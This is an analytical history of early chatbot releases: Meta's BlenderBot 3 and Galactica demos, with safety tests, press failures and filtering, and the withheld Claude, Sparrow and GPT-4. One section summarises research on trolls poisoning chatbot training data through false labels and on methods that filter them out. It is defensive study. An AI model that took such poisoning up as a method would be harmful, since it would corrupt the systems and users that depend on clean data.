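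Google might have kept Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer by offering a restricted demo in 2021, when they were asking for a public one. That would have given Google more influence over how the technology first reached the public and let it learn from outside users sooner. A restricted demo probably would not have satisfied Shazeer for long. He said the point of founding a start-up was to "maximally accelerate", and the chatbot Google offered the public a year later was restricted to talking about dogs.

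## BlenderBot 3, the demo Meta kept online, August 2022

On 5 August 2022, Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website, where any adult in the United States could talk to it about anything. Google let outsiders try LaMDA twenty days later, but only on a few set tasks. By Monday, 8 August, journalists had reported antisemitic replies from BlenderBot 3 and claims that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. Microsoft had taken Tay down within a day for similar output, but Meta left its demo running and defended it. The case gives some idea of what a lab can learn and what it risks by keeping a flawed chatbot online.

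The largest version of BlenderBot 3 had 175 billion weights, about 19 times as many as the largest version of the first BlenderBot. Meta made it by fine-tuning its own language model, OPT-175B. The bot could search the internet and store notes on what a user had told it.

### The release framework

Meta had published guidance on such releases a year earlier. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *BlenderBot 3* that they followed the framework of Dinan and colleagues, which covers chatbots that introduce harmful content, agree with it or give dangerous advice.

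Whether a chatbot's words are harmful can depend on the audience. One bot read out a news story saying that Santa Claus was definitely dead, which matters only if a child is listening. When researchers told Microsoft's Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, it agreed, replying "Heck women:(". Dinan and colleagues argue that better training data may make a chatbot less likely to make harmful remarks itself, but that the chatbot must recognise a dangerous situation to avoid agreeing with harmful remarks or giving dangerous advice.

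The framework has eight parts, which researchers can revisit as a project develops.

| Part | What researchers should do | What Meta did for BlenderBot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | State the purpose and consider other likely uses | Set out to collect conversations for research on chatbots that learn from users |
| Audience | Work out who will use the model and how many | Chose English-speaking adults in the United States |
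| Expected impact | List possible benefits and harms | Listed offensive replies, false authority on sensitive subjects, and users teaching the bot bad behaviour |
| Investigation | Test for those harms | Ran automatic tests and a small public trial |
| Wider viewpoints | Consult outside experts and affected people | Co-organised workshops, but described no outside review of this release |
| Policies | Limit access and use | Set terms of service and restricted the largest model's weights |
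| Transparency | Explain the model and its faults | Published its code, training log and test results, and kept a warning on screen |
| Feedback | Let users report problems, and act on the reports | Added a thumbs-down button with a list of reasons, and a contact address |

Anyone could download the versions with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. Researchers had to request the 175-billion-parameter version because Shuster and colleagues expected the potential for misuse to grow with size, as OpenAI had argued about GPT-2. Any American adult could still chat with the largest version in the demo. The two policies were consistent because Meta could switch off the demo but could not recall downloaded copies.

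The framework sets no standard that a model must meet before release, so a lab could complete all eight parts, find serious faults and still release its model. Dinan and colleagues called it a guide and said it should not block beneficial research except in extreme circumstances. Meta was also largely following its own advice, since Dinan and two of her six co-authors worked at Facebook. Shuster and colleagues thanked Dinan for help with the release decisions.

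### Filters and tests

The demo screened both the user's messages and the bot's replies. A classifier and a list of keywords checked each user message, and if either flagged it, the bot changed the subject. Otherwise the model decided whether to search the web or consult its notes, then drafted a reply, which went through the same checks. Mentions of self-harm or of medical subjects such as Covid triggered prewritten answers. Shuster and colleagues published an unsafe conversation about kidney transplants that these checks had missed.

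Meta tested the models without these filters on Safety Bench, a set of automatic tests that Dinan and colleagues had released with their framework. Each model replied to 180 messages or conversations in each of four settings. Three tools checked the replies: a list of offensive words, a safety classifier and a toxicity-scoring service called Perspective. The table shows the share of replies that at least one tool flagged.

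| What the model had to answer | First BlenderBot | BlenderBot 3, 3 billion weights | BlenderBot 3, 175 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly chat | 2.8% | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| Messages from Twitter | 15.6% | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| Openly offensive messages | 26.1% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| Conversations in which a person tries to provoke the bot | 16.1% | 21.7% | 27.8% |

The largest model did best in the first three settings but worst in the last, the hostile one, where about 50 of its 180 replies were flagged, compared with 29 (16%) for the first BlenderBot. The size of that gap is uncertain, partly because Dinan and colleagues had measured 23.3% for a version of the first BlenderBot in the same setting in 2021. The tools also make mistakes. The classifier once flagged the harmless reply "I'm more of a whiskey guy", and in a separate check it missed about half of the unsafe messages. Still, the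 hostile setting most resembled what had happened to Tay, and Meta had no evidence that its new model had improved there.

A second test checked whether the models agreed with statements that insulted a demographic group. A classifier judged 42.6% of the largest model's replies offensive, compared with 6.5% for the first BlenderBot. The largest model also did worse on a cruder measure, which treats any reply without a negative word as agreement. That measure can miss agreement, since DialoGPT often began "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and then agreed with the insult. The largest model did slightly better on a third measure, which counted replies with a positive tone.

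The filters would have stopped some of these replies, so Meta also tested the complete system with members of the public, recruited through a small advertising campaign. These users flagged 0.16% of the largest model's 9,197 messages, or about 15, as rude or inappropriate.

At a million messages a day, the same rate would produce

1,000,000 × 0.0016 = 1,600

flagged messages a day, or slightly more than one a minute. A count of 15 is also too small to fix the rate precisely. The true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.09% to 0.27%, or 900 to 2,700 messages a day. Shuster and colleagues wrote that zero would be desirable but that they wanted to collect failures so that researchers could learn from them. They gave no rate that would have stopped the launch.

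### The first weekend

Journalists quickly found failures. Bloomberg News reported in *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) that the bot claimed Trump had won the election and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Thorbecke (2022) reported in *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive* that it told CNN it was "alive" and "human" and had an Asian wife. Its descriptions of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ranged from "a good businessman" to "too creepy and manipulative".

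The technology blogger John Gruber asked BlenderBot 3 who had won the 2020 presidential election. It answered "Trump did, but only because of voter fraud" and added that it had been at home eating pizza. Gruber (2022) was astonished that Meta had not taken it down.

The filters were poorly suited to the election answers because Meta had trained its classifier to recognise toxic language, which a politely worded falsehood doesn't contain. Web search should have helped, but Shuster and colleagues had found that the model tended to copy from search results, including outdated and incorrect ones.

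Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, replied on 8 August in a note that Meta AI (2022) added to its launch announcement. She called the bot's offensive replies painful to see but argued that researchers needed public demos to build robust chatbots. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. Users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate, or about 290, although only a quarter of participants had given feedback. Pineau also said that users had to be over 18, accept that the bot might make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke it deliberately.

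Meta's position had some merit. It warned users about offensive replies before they started chatting, whereas Microsoft had promoted Tay as fun. The demo was also a private chat, while Tay had posted on Twitter. Meyer (2022), in *It is painful to see some of these offensive responses*, thought Meta's defence "actually fair enough", since few people would want a company to put such a bot into a full product without fixing it first.

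Meyer, writing from Berlin, also noted that limiting the demo to the United States probably saved Meta legal trouble, because Germany punishes Holocaust denial. But feedback from Americans alone might leave later versions with an American bias.

The promise not to provoke the bot was a weak safeguard, because people who enjoy provoking chatbots are unlikely to stop after ticking a box. It did give Meta grounds to blame users who broke it.

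### What the flags missed

Meta published better evidence the following June. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed about 228,000 conversations from the launch to 17 November 2022. They had three crowdworkers rate each message in a sample and compared the ratings with users' own flags.

| Type of conversation | Bot messages that users flagged as inappropriate | Bot messages that crowdworkers judged inappropriate |
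|---|---|---|
| All | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.10% | 0.6% |
| Hostile | 0.10% | 2.4% |

(The researchers called a conversation hostile if the demo's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. About a quarter met that definition.)

Crowdworkers judged about 1.1% of the bot's replies inappropriate, while users flagged only about 0.1%. The flags also didn't reflect that the bot behaved four times worse in hostile conversations, probably because people who had worked to get an offensive reply had little reason to report it. Many flags were also mistaken. Crowdworkers rated 46% of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate as good replies.

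Pineau's 0.11% was therefore an accurate count of complaints but a poor measure of how often the bot misbehaved. The trial before launch was also weak because, as Xu and colleagues reported, the people who came through the advertisements were much less hostile than those who arrived after the press coverage, and talked less about divisive politics and Meta. Microsoft's tests of Tay had a similar weakness.

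One of the crowdworkers' findings also supports Meta. They judged 10.3% of the users' messages inappropriate, a far higher share than of the bot's.

### Learning from hostile users

Meta wanted to train later versions on the demo's conversations, which gave hostile users a way to do lasting damage. BlenderBot 3's weights did not change while people talked to it, and Meta planned to retrain it in large batches, so researchers had time to remove bad material first. Meta also asked for permission more clearly than Scatter Lab had. The terms allowed Meta to release conversations for research, and users could untick a box to keep a conversation out.

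In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how to learn from users when some are trolls. They simulated users who each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe, and trained a classifier on 200 of these messages. The classifier's error rate was 4% when all the users were honest, and 31% when half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels.

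In their best method, they divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the part they had left out. After repeating this for every part, they discarded the messages where the user's label differed from the model's prediction, which cut the error rate to 19%. They also discarded everything from users whose labels differed too often, which cut it to 12%. Even if they had known exactly who the trolls were, the error rate would have been 8%, because removing the trolls' messages leaves less data to learn from.

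A gentler method gave each message a score:

score = α × t + (1 − α) × T

Here t is the probability the model gives to the user's label, T is the average of t over the same user's other messages, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5 and a message has a t of 0.7. It scores 0.8 if the user's average is 0.9, but only 0.45 if the average is 0.2. The researchers discarded low-scoring messages, which gave an error rate of 15%. In real BlenderBot 3 conversations, a version of this method was also better at finding bad messages than judging each message alone.

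None of the methods beat standard training against trolls who supplied only subtle abuse and labelled it all safe. Standard training had an error rate of 21% against these trolls, while the method that did best against ordinary trolls had an error rate of 28%. Ju and colleagues thought such behaviour realistic, so Meta could not rely on filtering to make users' data safe.

Shuster and colleagues accepted this and set a rule that Meta must not deploy a model retrained on users' conversations until researchers had sufficiently studied how the retraining affected its safety. They did not define "sufficiently".

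Later experiments showed why the rule was needed. Xu and colleagues retrained the 3-billion-parameter version to favour the kinds of replies people had rated good. Its replies improved overall, but the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. They then taught it to change the subject when a conversation became unsafe. Using one stock sentence to do this raised the safe share to 99.4%, but the bot repeated the sentence so often that an automatic judge rated only 39.7% of its replies good, down from 90.4%. Zo had annoyed its users in much the same way. Varying the sentence and adding examples of when not to use it brought the share of good replies back to 90.4% and kept the bot safe in 99.6% of the most hostile cases.

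Meta broadly followed its rule with BlenderBot 3x, the retrained 175-billion-parameter model. Before Meta tried it in the live demo, crowdworkers compared it with the original and judged 0.4% of its replies inappropriate, down from 1.3%. But that comparison used only conversations that Meta had judged safe, and the detailed results for hostile conversations came from a much smaller model. In the live trial, users flagged 0.07% of the new model's messages as inappropriate, compared with 0.15% of the old one's, though Meta's data had already shown that users leave most bad replies unflagged.

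Meta released more than 350,000 of the demo's conversations to other researchers, who had no comparable data from commercial chatbots. It is unclear when or why the demo closed, but the bad press in August was not the immediate cause. The demo was still collecting conversations after 17 November 2022, in the month that Meta withdrew Galactica, and the trial of BlenderBot 3x came later.

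## Galactica, the demo Meta closed within three days, November 2022

Galactica was a language model for scientific text, not a social chatbot. A user typed a question or the title of a document, and the model wrote an answer, an encyclopedia article, a literature review or a set of lecture notes. Meta opened a public web demo on 15 November 2022 and closed it on 17 November, after scientists complained that the model made up facts and references. Three months earlier, Meta had defended BlenderBot 3 against similar complaints and kept it online.

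### What Meta built

Galactica's developers came from Papers with Code, a start-up Meta had bought in 2019 that ran a website matching machine-learning papers with their code. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes five versions of the model, with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 30 billion and 120 billion weights. The developers trained the model on 106 billion tokens of text. About 83% came from 48 million scientific papers, and most of the rest from computer code, reference works and databases of chemicals and proteins. Only 1% came from the general web, because the developers wanted to see whether a small, carefully chosen collection could produce a good model.

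Galactica outperformed other language models on several tests. Its largest version correctly wrote out 68.2% of 434 well-known equations, compared with 49.0% for GPT-3. On a set of difficult mathematics problems it scored 20.4%, while Google's PaLM, more than four times as large, scored 8.8%. It also set a record of 77.6% on a test of questions about medical research, although its training data included practice questions from that test. DeepMind's Chinchilla beat it in high-school biology, chemistry and physics.

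In Galactica's training text, Taylor and colleagues put a marker before and after each reference, and between the markers they wrote the cited paper's title and an author's surname. To cite something, Galactica produced the opening marker and then wrote a title, token by token. The researchers had also tried giving each paper a code of letters and digits. Titles made the citation predictions more accurate, but the smaller models were more likely to invent them, since a title consists of ordinary words that a model can recombine.

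They then tested whether the model could name the right paper, and compared it with conventional search systems.

| What Galactica had to cite | Number of items | Largest Galactica | Best search system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper that introduced a machine-learning method or dataset | 644 | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| The paper that introduced a concept in another field | 110 | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| The reference an author had used at a given point in a paper | 1,869 | 36.6% | 8.2% |

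Galactica clearly beat the search systems, but in the last test almost two-thirds of its references differed from the author's. Some would have been reasonable alternatives and others may not have existed, but both counted equally as errors. Every item had a real paper as its answer, so the test could not show what Galactica would cite for a claim that no paper supports.

The demo's settings made invented references more likely. Ross Taylor, who led the research, told Nathan Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the team had raised the model's temperature to 0.7 to improve its prose. Temperature, T, controls how often a program departs from the likeliest next token. The program raises each token's probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

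new probability of token i = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

When the temperature is close to zero, the program always picks the most likely token. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.7 these become 69%, 26% and 5%, so the program picks the second or third candidate almost a third of the time. That variety makes an essay less repetitive, but one unexpected word can turn a real paper's title into the title of a paper that doesn't exist. Temperature probably isn't the whole explanation, because the largest model often missed the author's reference in the team's own test.

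### From launch to closure

On Tuesday 15 November, Papers with Code announced on Twitter that Galactica could "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles", among other things. On the demo's website, Meta called the model "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe", according to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that it would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

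Within hours, scientists were posting Galactica's mistakes. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked it about subjects he knew well and found that it cited papers that did not exist, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). MIT Technology Review found that it sometimes credited invented papers to real researchers, which makes the mistake harder to notice because a reader who recognises the name has less reason to look the paper up.

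Other users posted false articles. Galactica generated articles about the history of bears in space as readily as about the speed of light. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked it for an encyclopedia entry on himself and judged 85% of the entry to be wrong. The history of bears in space was obviously false, but Ars Technica noted that the model also got dates and animal names wrong, which only someone who knew the subject would catch.

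The most widely shared examples were harmful or bigoted. In *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean*, Greene (2022) described getting articles on the benefits of suicide, being white and eating crushed glass. Galactica recommended the glass as a source of "dietary silicon", which is a real subject of research.

Meta had installed a word filter, but like the one in Microsoft's Zo, it blocked the wrong requests. MIT Technology Review reported that Galactica rejected requests for text about racism or AIDS. The filter therefore hindered medical researchers, yet it let the article on glass through.

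Some of its output was good. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog posted an article on word embeddings, a way of representing words as lists of numbers, that was clear and largely correct. (The reader had asked for a Wikipedia article, and the text referred to itself as a paper.)

Meta closed the demo on Thursday. It thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now", but that the models were still available to researchers. LeCun tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

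### What stayed available

Meta withdrew only the demo on the website. All five models remained available for download under a noncommercial licence, and in July 2026 Hugging Face still offered the largest. The description there, Meta AI's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, warns that the model is "often prone to hallucination" and advises against using it in a product without safeguards. Taylor and colleagues had limited the size of the largest model so that other researchers could run it on a single server.

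Gelman (2022), in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work*, wondered what it meant to pause a demo while the models remained available. The pause protected people who might have trusted an article because they found it on Meta's website. As with DialoGPT, anyone with the skill and equipment could still run a private copy without the filter, for example to produce fake papers in bulk.

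### What Meta had tested

Taylor and colleagues tested Galactica for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, and it generally did better than the models they compared it with. In the main bias test, it chose between two versions of a sentence, one more stereotyped than the other, in each of 1,508 pairs. A model that favored neither version would choose the more stereotyped one 50% of the time. Galactica chose it 60.5% of the time, compared with 67.2% for GPT-3 and 69.5% for Meta's OPT-175B, though it was more biased than both on age.

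To measure toxicity, the researchers had Galactica continue the openings of 5,000 passages, producing 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each. Software then rated each continuation's toxicity. Galactica's scored much lower than those of the other models, but 20 tokens is roughly one sentence, and the software, like BlenderBot 3's classifier, could miss dangerous advice in polite prose. When Greene complained about the demo, LeCun told him to read this part of the paper, but its results did not address the kind of article Greene had posted.

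The truthfulness test was more relevant to the problem. The largest Galactica correctly answered 26% of its 817 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, compared with 21% for OPT-175B. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that "absolute performance is still low". The test did not measure how many errors a page-long article would contain, but such a low score was a clear warning about a model meant to write encyclopedia entries.

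The team therefore knew before launch that Galactica was unreliable. In a list of future work, Taylor and colleagues wrote that language models needed a way to verify their output, and called this "critical for production applications". They evidently thought a demo could go ahead without it. They judged the results mainly against other language models, such as OPT-175B, which was slightly less truthful than Galactica. This was reasonable in a research paper but of little help in deciding whether the public should use the model or could safely consult it about medicine.

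### The argument over danger

Black worried most that text that was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative" would slip into scientific papers. Researchers would be cited for work they had never done, other papers would copy those citations, and nobody would be able to remove them all. He didn't think a warning about hallucinations would be enough. Marcus predicted a huge increase in misinformation. The linguist Emily Bender objected to the whole idea because a language model learns how words occur together and has no separate access to the truth.

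LeCun compared Galactica to a driving assistant, which helps the driver but leaves them responsible for the car. In comments on Gelman's blog, he called it a "super predictive keyboard" for scientists and said most of its critics had never tried it. In his view, asking for an article in favour of eating glass and then calling the model dangerous was like demanding a ban on kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them.

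Gelman replied that requesting an article on eating glass was a legitimate way to find weaknesses, which LeCun had said was the demo's purpose. He also pointed out that only Meta, not the critics, could take the demo down.

The knife comparison is partly fair for the articles on glass and suicide, because users had to request them, but it doesn't fit the invented references. Black was using Galactica much as Meta had suggested, and a scientist could get a false citation without misusing the tool. LeCun's tweet about "relevant references" had encouraged people to rely on the citations it produced.

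The critics were less convincing about the scale of the danger. The Decoder noted that comparable language models were already available to download and that no flood of AI-written fake news had appeared. It also argued that if Meta stopped work on Galactica, scientists might turn to general models even less accurate than it. Marcus's prediction was about how people would use the technology, and that did not depend on whether Meta kept the demo online.

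Some scientists took a middle view. Miles Cranmer, an astrophysicist at Princeton, was pleased with the project but advised people never to trust its output as is. In *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, praised the research but wished Meta had assessed the benefits and risks more thoroughly before opening the demo. His position fits the evidence best, since the Galactica paper contained valuable work and Meta could have published it without a public website.

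In *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025) attribute the gap between Meta's promises and Galactica's output to the way the model works. They also argue that language models cannot do strong abduction, which means forming a hypothesis that would explain a surprising observation. The failures of one model from 2022 are weak evidence for a claim about language models in general. Finally, they argue that a model that selects what scientists read could steer science and leave less room for chance discoveries.

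The third concern, a bias towards papers that were already popular, would remain even if Galactica never invented anything. Ross Taylor and colleagues had found that this bias shrank as the model grew but did not disappear. Taylor told Lambert that it had been the team's main worry, because they had an agreement to build Galactica into Overleaf, a website where scientists write papers. If thousands of authors had accepted Galactica's suggestions, famous papers would have gained still more citations.

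### How Meta's researchers explained it later

Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, discussed Galactica a year later in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model* (2023). She said Galactica was "absolutely a research project" with a low-key release, and that Meta had probably misjudged what people would expect of it. Meta closed the demo so that people "were not misled into using it". The demo had launched without a guide to responsible use, which Meta later learned to provide.

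Pineau said Meta had never intended people to write their papers with Galactica. But the public's expectations came at least partly from Meta. LeCun had announced on launch day that Galactica would generate a paper, and the planned Overleaf tool was meant to help authors write.

Ross Taylor was more self-critical. In November 2023 he wrote, in remarks quoted by Willison (2023), that his team of eight had been overstretched and had released a demo of a base model "without checks". A base model has had no further training in how to respond to people. The website carried four warnings about hallucination, and the team had assumed people would accept the model's faults in good faith. The team had also hoped to learn what scientists would ask the model, but journalists asked it about other things, and Taylor conceded that "we should have known better".

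In 2024 Taylor also told Lambert that the team had hurried because it wanted to be first, and because a demo was a quick way for eight people to learn what much larger rivals such as OpenAI might already know. The team had realised that the demo might be premature. The researchers were under competitive pressure even before ChatGPT, but it came from their own ambition, since Taylor said that language models were not a priority at Meta.

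In 2024 Taylor doubted that better training would have saved the demo, because people distrusted Meta after the controversies over the 2016 US election. By 2026 he put more weight on training. *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026) contrasts Galactica with ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained on people's judgements of its replies and launched two weeks after Galactica. He called the pair a kind of natural experiment, but the comparison is loose because the systems also had different makers, purposes and promises made for them.

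It remains unclear who closed the demo and why. LeCun wrote on Gelman's blog that the team itself decided to close it because they were so distraught by the reaction, without pressure from managers or the publicity department. Pineau explained the closure as a way to protect users. Taylor told Lambert he wasn't sure he could discuss the true reasons, and that people would be astonished if they knew them. LeCun's account came within days and is the most specific, but he was defending his colleagues, and Taylor's remark suggests it is incomplete.

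The outcry led Meta to restrict access to the weights of its next language model, LLaMA, although critics had mostly attacked Galactica's demo. In February 2023, when someone asked LeCun why researchers had to apply for LLaMA, he answered that people had thrown "vitriol" at Meta the last time it made a model available to everyone.

### Why Meta kept one demo and closed the other

| | BlenderBot 3 | Galactica |
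|---|---|---|
| Meta's description | A research chatbot that would learn from its users | A new way to find and write scientific knowledge |
| Who could use the demo | Adults in the United States | Anyone who visited the website |
| Warnings | An on-screen notice, and terms that users had to accept | Four notices about hallucination |
| Most prominent critics | Journalists | Scientists and AI researchers, along with journalists |
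| Largest model's weights | On request | Free to download |
| Meta's response | Defended the demo and kept it running | Closed the demo within three days |

Meta was stricter with BlenderBot 3's weights than with Galactica's, but more patient with BlenderBot 3's demo. Offensive output can't explain the difference, because BlenderBot 3's replies were also offensive. Warnings don't explain much either, because both demos told people to expect false statements. BlenderBot 3's warnings were only somewhat stronger, in that users had to agree to them.

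Meta's claims at launch are a better explanation. Meta had presented BlenderBot 3 as a flawed chatbot that needed the public's help, so its bad replies were roughly what Meta had told people to expect. Galactica's false references contradicted Meta's presentation of it as a source of knowledge. Pineau's own account, that expectations were far ahead of the research, supports this.

Unlike the journalists who disliked BlenderBot 3, Galactica's critics included its intended users, scientists. Papers with Code depended on researchers' goodwill, and its staff belonged to the same profession as Black and Marcus. If LeCun is right that the team was distraught and decided to close the demo itself, rejection by fellow researchers probably mattered more than bad press.

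Hostile users were also more useful to BlenderBot 3's researchers, who could use even abusive conversations as data. Galactica's team wanted to know what scientists would ask, and it learned very little about that from thousands of requests for absurd articles. After two days, the demo was damaging the project's reputation.

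## Claude, Sparrow and GPT-4, finished but unreleased in 2022

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks after Meta closed Galactica's demo. By then Anthropic, DeepMind (a British lab owned by Google's parent company) and OpenAI itself each had another conversational model that the public could not use.

| Model | State before ChatGPT's launch | Reasons the lab gave for waiting | Outcome |
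|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Trained in the spring of 2022 | Safety research and, in later accounts, fear of an arms race | Released in March 2023 |
| Sparrow (DeepMind) | Described in a paper in September 2022 | Biases and other flaws | Never released to the public |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Trained by August 2022, then improved further | Safety work and, in part, fear of a race | Released in March 2023 |

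### Anthropic's accounts of Claude

Dario Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021. By the summer of 2022, the company had about 50 employees and a chatbot, Claude, that awed the team working on it. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 Time profile, that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune but chose to keep testing Claude internally.

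Anthropic explained the decision publicly on 8 March 2023. It wrote that it had prioritized using Claude for safety research, and had begun deploying it once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had shrunk. Just before that statement, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish work on making AI more capable because it did not want to speed up such progress. It also warned that rapid progress could set off races in which companies deploy untrustworthy systems, but did not directly give this as its reason for holding Claude back.

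In later interviews, Amodei gave avoiding a race as the main reason for withholding Claude. He told Perrigo in 2024 that he suspected he had done the right thing, "but it's not totally clear-cut". According to NDTV, he said on the February 2026 podcast that Anthropic felt able to release Claude once someone else had started the race, "but probably the world gained a few months". In November 2026, when Anthropic was first selling shares to the public, its founders told investors there was one decision they were prepared to make again. In *Anthropic*, Singh appears to mean the decision to withhold Claude.

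Between 2023 and 2026, the emphasis in accounts of the decision shifted from what Anthropic did with Claude to the harm it was said to have prevented. The story had also become valuable to the company. Perrigo found that many people concerned with AI safety saw the decision not to release Claude in 2022 as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money.

In both the 2023 statement and the 2026 account, Anthropic's condition for releasing Claude depended on what rivals had released. Anthropic cited no safety score that Claude had to reach and no test result that had changed since the spring of 2022. It may have had internal standards, but it did not present them as the reason for the timing. A condition based on rivals addresses a lab's fear of a race, but it does not protect users from dangerous medical advice. The gap between Claude and public models would have narrowed even if Claude had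 given such advice in 2022 and still gave it in March 2023.

The condition was also vague, because the gap could shrink without closing. On the forum LessWrong, readers discussing Anthropic's statement wondered whether Claude was still ahead of every public model when the company began deploying it. If it was, its release advanced the public frontier, even if only slightly. One reader recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front in capabilities but not at the very front. A year after Claude's release, Anthropic released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable system available to the public, so the company did not treat staying behind its rivals as a lasting rule.

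### The prisoner's dilemma

Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners must each decide whether to betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both stay silent. For two AI labs, the choices are to release or wait. The numbers here are invented, and higher is better.

| | OpenAI waits | OpenAI releases |
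|---|---|---|
| Anthropic waits | 3 for each | 0 for Anthropic, 4 for OpenAI |
| Anthropic releases | 4 for Anthropic, 0 for OpenAI | 1 for each |

If OpenAI waits, Anthropic gets 4 points by releasing and 3 by waiting. If OpenAI releases, Anthropic gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. OpenAI's position is the same, so both release and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited. Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted to change the industry so that everyone had an incentive to do the right thing.

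The comparison to the prisoner's dilemma explains why caution puts a lab at a disadvantage, but Anthropic was better off in one respect than the prisoners, who each choose once without knowing what the other will do. Anthropic could watch what OpenAI did and release Claude a few months later, so it lost its lead but kept its place in the market. The comparison also assumes that both labs would prefer that both wait, but OpenAI may not have, because it regarded learning from deployed models as part of making them safer.

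One way out of the dilemma is for each side to see that the other is holding back and to believe that it will continue to do so. Anthropic did not explain its restraint publicly until after ChatGPT's launch. A rival that heard about Claude in 2022 could easily have assumed that a release was coming. If Anthropic had announced that it was holding back a powerful chatbot, it might have reassured OpenAI, but it would also have revealed to every other lab that such a chatbot existed.

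### Did withholding Claude slow the race?

A Reuters report from June 2026, carried by Daily Sabah, suggests that OpenAI heard about Claude and drew the wrong conclusion. OpenAI already had people working on a "super-assistant", and its co-founder John Schulman was reportedly building a chat interface separately. According to four unnamed people, the company had at one point considered launching an assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. "We got to ship this in two weeks," one of the people recalled.

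If this is right, the effect of Anthropic's restraint depends on the alternative one compares it with.

| What might have happened | When the first of these chatbots would have reached the public |
|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude soon after finishing it | About August 2022 |
| Anthropic withholds Claude, and OpenAI hears rumours of it | 30 November 2022 |
| Anthropic withholds Claude, and OpenAI hears nothing | Perhaps March 2023 |

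Amodei is probably right that withholding Claude gained the world a few months, although the gain was three or four months at most. It could have been smaller, because Claude, coming from a little-known company with 50 employees, might not have caused the sensation that ChatGPT did. Labs were also competing before November 2022, as the hurried launch of Galactica shows.

Anthropic's critics can compare OpenAI's actual launch with what would have happened if OpenAI had known nothing of Claude. By that comparison, building Claude may have brought the race forward by more than three months, even though Anthropic kept it from the public. Withholding Claude slowed the race compared with releasing it, but not building it, or keeping it completely secret, might have slowed the race more.

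The evidence that Claude hastened ChatGPT was weak for a long time. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought that knowledge of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. Their best guess, which they gave only about a 30% chance, was that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone saw or heard about an impressive demo. The Reuters report is much better evidence because it relies on four people and gives a date, an earlier plan and a reason for changing it. But the sources are anonymous, they spoke more than three years later, and the two companies had become bitter rivals preparing to sell shares. Readers also can't tell whether the four people witnessed Altman's decision or heard about it from the same colleague.

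The report supports a narrower claim than the commenter's. It concerns rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and does not show that anyone at OpenAI had used Claude or copied anything from it. OpenAI probably had little to learn from knowing that such a chatbot was possible, since it was working on its own and had finished training GPT-4 that August. Anthropic's interest in chatbots was already public. In September, the Sparrow paper, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022), had compared Sparrow with published work on "the Anthropic assistant". Altman's alarm was probably about the prospect of a competing product. There is fairly good evidence that Claude affected the timing of ChatGPT's launch, but little evidence that it affected OpenAI's decision to launch a chatbot.

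Another LessWrong commenter replied that OpenAI, not Anthropic, had chosen to launch ChatGPT, and that Anthropic deserved credit for resisting the same temptation. The commenter ranked five courses of action by how much they speed up AI development, from least to most: building nothing, building a system in complete secrecy, building one that competitors learn about, promoting one with public demos, and releasing one with publicity. On this ranking, Anthropic took the third course and OpenAI the fifth. A third participant accepted the ranking but warned against praising a company merely because it could have done something worse.

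Perrigo estimated that holding back Claude probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei said the company had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, according to the Reuters report. Its later success does not show that the sacrifice was small, because a young company with little money could not have counted on recovering. The sacrifice shows that Anthropic was sincere, but it does not show that holding Claude back worked.

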